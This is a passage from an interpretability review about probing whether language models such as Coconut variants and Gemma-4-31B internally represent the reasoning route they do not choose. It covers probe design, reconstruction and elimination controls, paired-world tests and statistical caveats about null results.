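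There was already a hint of this in the original study, where Hao and colleagues trained a version that replaces each thought with a fixed "pause" token, so that no vector passes from one step to the next. It solved 96.6 per cent of the ProsQA puzzles, almost the same as Coconut's 97.0. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) retrained both versions and found the same apparent breadth-first search in each. The probability of the correct nodes rose from one step to the next, and the spread over nodes narrowed. The pattern therefore can't come from feeding vectors back.

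The pause tokens' activations might also contain several nodes, so this control doesn't rule out a sum. But other tests by Aswal and colleagues show that the models hardly need such a sum to answer. Removing the thoughts from Coconut lowered its accuracy from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent. Copying thoughts from one puzzle into a run on another with a different answer did nothing to restore the first puzzle's output, whereas copying activations from the prompt restored much of it.

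The thoughts sometimes do affect the answer. On arithmetic problems, removing them lowered Coconut's accuracy from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent. Even on the graph puzzles, greatly amplifying the most influential directions in the thoughts changed more answers than amplifying random ones. Aswal and colleagues conclude that a thought's influence is a matter of degree. However, a direction can change an answer when amplified without representing a route.

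The best evidence that a continuous thought can hold several routes at once comes from networks trained from scratch. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the thoughts from a two-layer network, its accuracy fell from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent. When they read the thoughts as words, the correct next node usually had the highest probability, but nodes on wrong branches kept a substantial share. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' findings in their own two-layer network. Differences in training may therefore explain much of the disagreement between studies, since a pretrained model can already use shortcuts that a new network has not learned.

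These results still don't show that a network uses each node in the sum separately. Accuracy without the thoughts was 13.8 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the question's two answers, so removing the thoughts probably does more than take away the information they contain. The probabilities are also averages over many puzzles, so they can't show how many nodes a particular thought contains.

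A more precise experiment would remove a single node from one thought in a single puzzle. If a trained network works like the hand-built one, removing E from the second thought should keep F out of the third but leave C there. If C disappears too, the network isn't treating the nodes as separate items. If F still appears in the third thought, the network must be getting it from somewhere other than the sum.

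## An unchosen route in Gemma: a test against reconstruction

An experimenter can change one option in the prompt and leave the rest alone, instead of removing that option from the network's activations. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) did this with Gemma-4-31B, an open language model from Google. The model chose between two routes through a small graph, and Sion used a probe to identify a state on the route the model didn't choose. The probe failed its main test. Follow-up work showed that this probe was unlikely to succeed, and that a better one could have succeeded without reading anything about the unchosen route.

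### A choice between A and B

Each prompt describes a graph in text. Two actions, A and B, lead into separate branches that end in different rewards. An invented example, in which A is the better action, looks like this:

A → c1 → c2 → c3 → reward 9

B → u1 → u2 → u3 → reward 4

The names c and u stand for "chosen" and "unchosen". The real prompts use arbitrary labels and give the rules one step at a time, so the model has to link several rules to find out where an action leads. The model must answer with a single letter, and Sion counted the letter with the higher logit as its choice.

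The activations come from the last token before the answer. When written reasoning is off, Gemma's chat format still includes an empty reasoning block, according to Google DeepMind's documentation page, *Gemma 4 31B*. The recorded token closes that block, so the model had written nothing about either route.

A model that guesses may not represent any route, so Sion first checked that the model could do the task. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, chose correctly in 9 of 16 graphs with two steps per route, too few to continue. Two models with about 32 billion parameters got 61 and 55 per cent. Gemma got all 40 right, and in a new set it got 60 of 60 two-step graphs and 48 of 60 four-step graphs. Gemma can evidently use the rules, but these results don't show how.

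Sion had planned to have the probe predict the last state on the unchosen route, but in all 300 pilot graphs this state had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a program could find it by looking for the smallest number. The new target was u2, the second state on the unchosen route in four-step graphs. A program can still find u2 by starting from the lowest reward and following the rules backwards, so even a successful probe wouldn't have shown that Gemma had followed the route forwards.

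### The sealed test

The probe gives each of the six intermediate states a score:

score(c) = zᵀ U Vᵀ e(c)

Here z is the activation at the last token and e(c) is a vector for the candidate's label, called its key. The learned weight matrices U and V reduce each vector to a few numbers (eight in the final version). The probe scores each candidate by the dot product of the two reduced vectors and selects the one with the highest score. The key is the average of the fixed embeddings of the label's tokens. Sion chose this key because it doesn't depend on the prompt, since a key that did might already contain the solved graph.

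The main score is the fraction of pairs of related graphs for which the probe predicts u2 correctly in both graphs. Independent random guesses among six candidates would be correct in both graphs for about 2.8% of pairs (1/6 × 1/6).

Choosing a layer, the size of U and V, and other settings took 408 training runs, and with that many, one may look good by luck. Sion therefore chose the settings on one collection of graphs, froze the probe, and tested it only once on a sealed collection of 300 new graph families, each containing 16 variants of one graph. The best settings had scored only 0.030 during development, so the final test was likely to fail, but changing the method at that stage would have defeated the purpose of sealing the data.

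The probe had to beat four baselines to pass. Excluding the graphs in which Gemma chose wrongly left 293 pairs from 200 families. The probe scored 0.020.

| Baseline | Score | Probe minus baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the prompt's word embeddings | 0.000 | 0.020 (0.007 to 0.038) |
| The same probe trained on shuffled answers | 0.020 | 0.000 (−0.021 to 0.020) |
| Seven text features and the model's choice | 0.195 | −0.174 (−0.220 to −0.129) |
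| Probes for the other states, then elimination | about 0.020 | 0.001 (−0.016 to 0.020) |

The baseline that uses text features and the choice scores about seven times the chance rate of 0.028, without tracing a path through the graph or receiving any activations. A probe score of 0.15 would therefore have been well above chance but still below this baseline.

Losing to a baseline doesn't always mean that the activations add nothing. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that an activation may contain exactly what the baseline lacks. Suppose that text features identify u2 in easy graphs and the activations identify it only in a few hard ones. The probe would lose overall, but a probe that received both would beat the text features. Hewitt and colleagues therefore measure

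gain = score(baseline and activation) − score(baseline alone)

This correction probably would not have made the original probe work, since it scored no better than guessing. It matters more for later versions that could decode some information.

### Unreadable labels and an easy elimination

To find out why the probe failed, Sion tested it on an easier target, c1, the first state on the chosen route. This state appears directly in the prompt, and a simple text-based program found it easily, but the probe's accuracy was close to chance. Other probes could read the model's choice from the same activations with 97 to 100 per cent accuracy, so the recordings were not the problem. The fixed keys were a poor way to identify arbitrary labels. Because the probe could not identify a state on the chosen route, its results provide no evidence about the unchosen one.

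The obvious fix was to use Gemma's own activations as keys, taken from the position where the prompt first leads to each candidate. In a rule such as "u1 → u2", the key for u2 comes from the token position of "u2". With these keys, accuracy on c1 rose to about 96%, and the probe identified u2 correctly in both members of 68.8% of pairs.

That looks like good evidence that Gemma represents the route it doesn't take. But only two states in each graph are two steps from the start, c2 and u2. Anyone who knows both labels and can recognise c2 also knows u2:

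H(u2 | c2, the two states at that depth) = 0

Sion built a control that predicts c2 and then names the other state. It scored 0.818, well above the direct probe's 0.688, so the probe's score doesn't require any information about the unchosen route beyond what follows from the chosen one. More graphs would not have helped, because this elimination works in every graph of this design. Sion had already written the plan for a new sealed test, but abandoned it.

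A control that received only the choice and the new keys, and had as many parameters as the probe, scored 0.403, while a simpler linear control scored 0.571. Using only the weaker control could have hidden the problem. A control with as many parameters as the probe isn't necessarily as good at the task.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating an analysis on a network with random weights. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to photographs in a dead fish. Comparing against a random network helps test whether training made something readable, but it wouldn't have exposed the elimination. Training could make c2 easier to read, and the probe would then name u2 more accurately on the trained network than on the random one, even if neither network represented the unchosen route.

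Other methods have the same weakness. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that use a second language model to describe activations in words, as the later study of the "rabbit" couplet did. On six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, the best method averaged 0.64 with Llama 3. The same model also averaged 0.64 when given the original text instead of activations. The researchers could also rebuild much of the text from the activations, so a correct description may reveal little beyond the prompt.

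### Two worlds with the same choice

The repaired experiment gives the unchosen branch two possible continuations. In a simplified version, A is the better action and B leads to state P. From P, the route can continue to Q or R, one of which leads to a reward and the other to a dead end.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same in both | P → Q, P → R | P → Q, P → R |
| Swapped | Q → X, R → Y | R → X, Q → Y |
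| Same in both | X leads to a reward, Y to a dead end | X leads to a reward, Y to a dead end |
| Correct answer for the probe | Q | R |

The best reward available through B is the same in both worlds, so A remains the better action. The chosen route is also the same, so recognising it no longer helps to distinguish Q from R.

The two worlds also have to use every label equally often. In early drafts, the state that led to the reward appeared more often than the one that led to the dead end, so a program could find the answer by counting. Sion lengthened the dead ends until the counts matched.

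The order of the rules determines what the keys can contain. In "late" pairs, the prompt gives P → Q and P → R before either of the swapped rules, so the swapped rules cannot affect the keys for Q and R, which are the same in both worlds. Sion confirmed that these keys matched to the last bit in 1,000 pairs. The activation at the end of the prompt can still differ, because by then the model has read the swapped rules.

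A decoder that receives only the choice, the two candidates and their keys can't average more than 0.5 on these pairs:

1. Its inputs are the same in both worlds, so it names Q with the same probability q in each, and R with the same probability r.
2. Q is correct only in World 1 and R only in World 2, so its average accuracy is (q + r)/2.
3. The probabilities q and r can't add up to more than 1, so its accuracy can't exceed 1/2.

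Without randomness, the decoder gives the same answer twice and is right at most once. A score reliably above 0.5 would therefore have to come from something that depends on the swapped rules, which for this probe is the activation at the end of the prompt.

The proof rules out only decoders with those inputs. A probe could still beat 0.5 even if Gemma never represented B's route as an option, because the final activation might contain a general summary of the graph or the result of working backwards from the reward. The paired worlds test selective change, one of the four working conditions for a candidate, but a network can meet that condition by accurately recording the rules.

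### Why chance for a pair isn't always 0.25

Sion first planned to count a pair as a success only if the probe was right in both worlds, and to compare the success rate with 0.25. Two independent guesses between Q and R would give that rate, but a probe's two predictions need not be independent.

| Answer in World 1 | Answer in World 2 | Number correct |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Q | 1 |
| R | R | 1 |
| Q | R | 2 |
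| R | Q | 0 |

With independent guesses, each row has a probability of 0.25. Suppose instead that the probe reacts to some difference between the worlds without detecting which state leads to the reward. It might always switch its answer, with either direction equally likely. Only the last two rows then occur, each half the time, so the probe gets both worlds right in 50 per cent of pairs. In simulations of such a probe, the planned test gave a positive result every time.

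The average accuracy per world is 0.5 with either kind of guessing, so Sion switched to that measure before recording any activations for the new experiment. The test now measures how far each family's average lies from 0.5, randomly flips the signs of these differences many times, and counts how often the resulting overall average is at least as high as the real one. In simulations without any real signal, the false positive rate was 2.5 per cent for independent guesses and 2.2 per cent for opposite ones, within the intended limit of 2.5 per cent.

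### What the probe could read

A positive control is a test on something the instrument ought to detect. Without one, a negative result might just mean that the instrument doesn't work. In the first run of the repaired experiment, accuracy on the unchosen continuation was 0.479 in late pairs. But the run was inconclusive because the probe scored only 0.399 in the main positive control, where it had to pick c1 out of twelve candidates, and Sion had set the minimum at 0.80.

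A second run added 3,000 worlds. Sion used 700 families to train the probe, 100 to choose a layer and another 200 to evaluate it. The choice of layer depended only on the control for c1, so it couldn't favour a particular result for the unchosen route. The evaluation gave these results:

| What the probe had to name | Accuracy | 95% interval | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1, out of twelve candidates | 0.886 | 0.855 to 0.915 | 0.083 |
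| Chosen continuation | 0.756 | 0.720 to 0.795 | 0.5 |
| Unchosen continuation, late pairs | 0.521 | 0.480 to 0.557 | 0.5 |
| Unchosen continuation, early pairs | 0.703 | 0.648 to 0.758 | 0.5 |

The result for c1 shows that the probe can now connect an activation to a label. This is a fairly easy test, because in the earlier task a control with only the chosen letter and the keys could sometimes identify c1 perfectly. The chosen continuation is a better comparison, since the probe again has to identify which of two states leads to a reward. However, this score covers all variants of the graphs, including ones in which the keys may help, so it doesn't establish that the probe can succeed when the keys are identical.

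A small later analysis comes closer to a matching control. In 26 families, the rules happened to be ordered so that swapping the chosen continuations left their keys unchanged. The probe scored 0.712 on these families, with an interval from 0.596 to 0.827, while controls without the final activation scored exactly 0.50. So for the chosen route, the activation before the answer seems to contain readable information about which state leads on.

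For the unchosen route in late pairs, the p-value was 0.18, meaning that a score this high would occur about 18 per cent of the time if there were no signal. The experiment therefore didn't detect information about the unchosen continuation, even though the probe had passed its controls.

In early pairs, the swapped rules come before the rules that supply the keys. By the time Gemma reads "P → Q", it may already have read that Q leads to X, and the key for Q can include that information. From the 0.703 result, we can conclude that the activations contain readable information about the unchosen branch in this condition. The result doesn't show that this information is in the final activation, or that Gemma has combined it into a route.

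The keys alone don't seem to explain the early result. A control that received only the keys scored 0.445, and the strongest of three controls scored 0.517, which is 0.186 below the full probe. The key for Q may contain the fact that Q leads to X, and the final activation may contain the fact that X leads to a reward. The probe could then join the two facts itself. Sion also warns that the controls were trained on a mixture of variants, and that it is unknown how well they handle early pairs in particular.

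The difference between the chosen and unchosen routes may be the most interesting result. In the 25 families that allowed a comparison, the chosen continuation had an advantage of 0.26 (interval 0.12 to 0.40). This would make sense if Gemma kept details of the route it was about to take and dropped those of the other, much as the Sokoban network suppresses the losing route. But Sion noticed the difference only after seeing the data, and the experiment enforced the late order only on the unchosen branch. The two branches also used different decoders and different criteria for including a graph. A fair comparison would need the same order on both branches and a new sealed test.

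### Contrasts for content, process and cause

Sion sets out four contrasts, each meant to support a different claim:

| Contrast | What the experimenter does | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative specificity | Changes an unchosen continuation and keeps the choice the same | Yes |
| Resistance to reconstruction | Compares the probe with decoders that use the prompt, the choice or the keys | Yes |
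| Prospective computation | Measures how internal activity changes as the search becomes harder | No |
| Causal intervention | Changes the representation of a possible future and measures the effect | No |

The contrast for prospective computation tests whether the network assembles the route while choosing or just has the relevant facts available. It is partly inspired by studies of rats at difficult maze junctions, where activity in the hippocampus represented places ahead of the animal, first along one path and then along another. A probe at one token position can't detect a sequence like that. Comparing layers wouldn't be a direct substitute, because successive layers are steps in a computation and need not correspond to successive places on a route.

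The causal contrast would test whether a represented route competes to determine the answer. The paired worlds are poorly suited to this because A is correct in both. If a researcher copied activations from World 1 into World 2, the model would be expected to answer A whether or not it had represented B's route. A better pair would change the reward at the end of B's route enough to make B the better action. The researcher could then look for a change to the representation of B's route that makes the model switch its answer, and check that this change leaves the representation of A's route intact.

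### A missed signal and a missing representation

A p-value of 0.18 isn't evidence that the unchosen continuation is absent. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains that a conventional p-value can count against the hypothesis of no effect but can never support it. According to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, an equivalence test can show that any effect is too small to matter, though not that it is exactly zero. To use one here, a researcher would have to decide in advance the smallest effect that would matter.

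The interval does put a rough limit on what this probe could read. If it knew the answer in a share f of worlds and guessed in the others, its accuracy would be

0.5 + f/2

The upper end of the interval, 0.557, corresponds to having the answer available in about 11 per cent of worlds, compared with about 42 per cent for the chosen route's 0.712. A signal as strong as the chosen route's would be hard to reconcile with the data for the unchosen route, but a weak signal is compatible with them. Sion estimated that a sealed test with 600 families would have only a 35 per cent chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 and decided not to run it, so the late result is exploratory.

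There is also a mathematical reason why a failed probe doesn't show that information is missing. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in standard transformers, two different prompts almost certainly produce different activations at the last token. The theorem assumes more exact arithmetic than computers use, but no two prompts had the same activation in billions of comparisons on six models. The activations for World 1 and World 2 should therefore also differ at the end of the prompt. With unlimited computation, a decoder could in principle recover the whole prompt from that activation and solve the graph itself.

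A positive result would therefore have the same weakness as the street probes in the taxi network, because the decoder might compute the answer itself. Hewitt and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring only the information that a particular family of probes can use. By that standard, the late result shows only what one kind of probe could extract. Another kind might succeed if, for instance, Gemma encodes the continuation by its place in the prompt instead of its label.

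Measuring at a single point also limits the test. Gemma could represent the unchosen route at the token positions of the rules and read it from there when needed, as the tree-solving network does with its stored pieces of path. The activations at the swapped rules must differ between the worlds, but the probe uses keys from earlier positions and an activation from the end.

The task may also not require Gemma to keep the target at the end of the prompt. After computing that A leads to 9 and B to 4, Gemma can answer without representing whether B's route passes through Q or R. An activation that represented B together with its reward could still count as representing a candidate action with a consequence, but a probe couldn't use it to identify Q. The earlier probes could decode the difference between the two rewards with a score of about 0.93. Gemma may need only that difference to answer,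 though representing the difference alone wouldn't amount to representing two options.

All the results come from one model, and only from graphs on which it chose correctly, which were about 72 per cent of the graphs in the repaired task. The findings don't contradict the positive result that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues obtained with small path-finding networks, because their unused path was a second correct answer, whereas the unchosen route here is always the worse one. A network may be more likely to preserve an equally good alternative than one it has ruled out.

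A useful next experiment would put the swapped rules late on both branches, record activations at those rules as well as at the end, and vary how close the two rewards are. If Gemma keeps an alternative only while it is a serious contender, the unchosen continuation should become easier to read from the activations as the rewards get closer. The experiment should be inexpensive, since the computing for all the experiments in Sion's study cost about four dollars.
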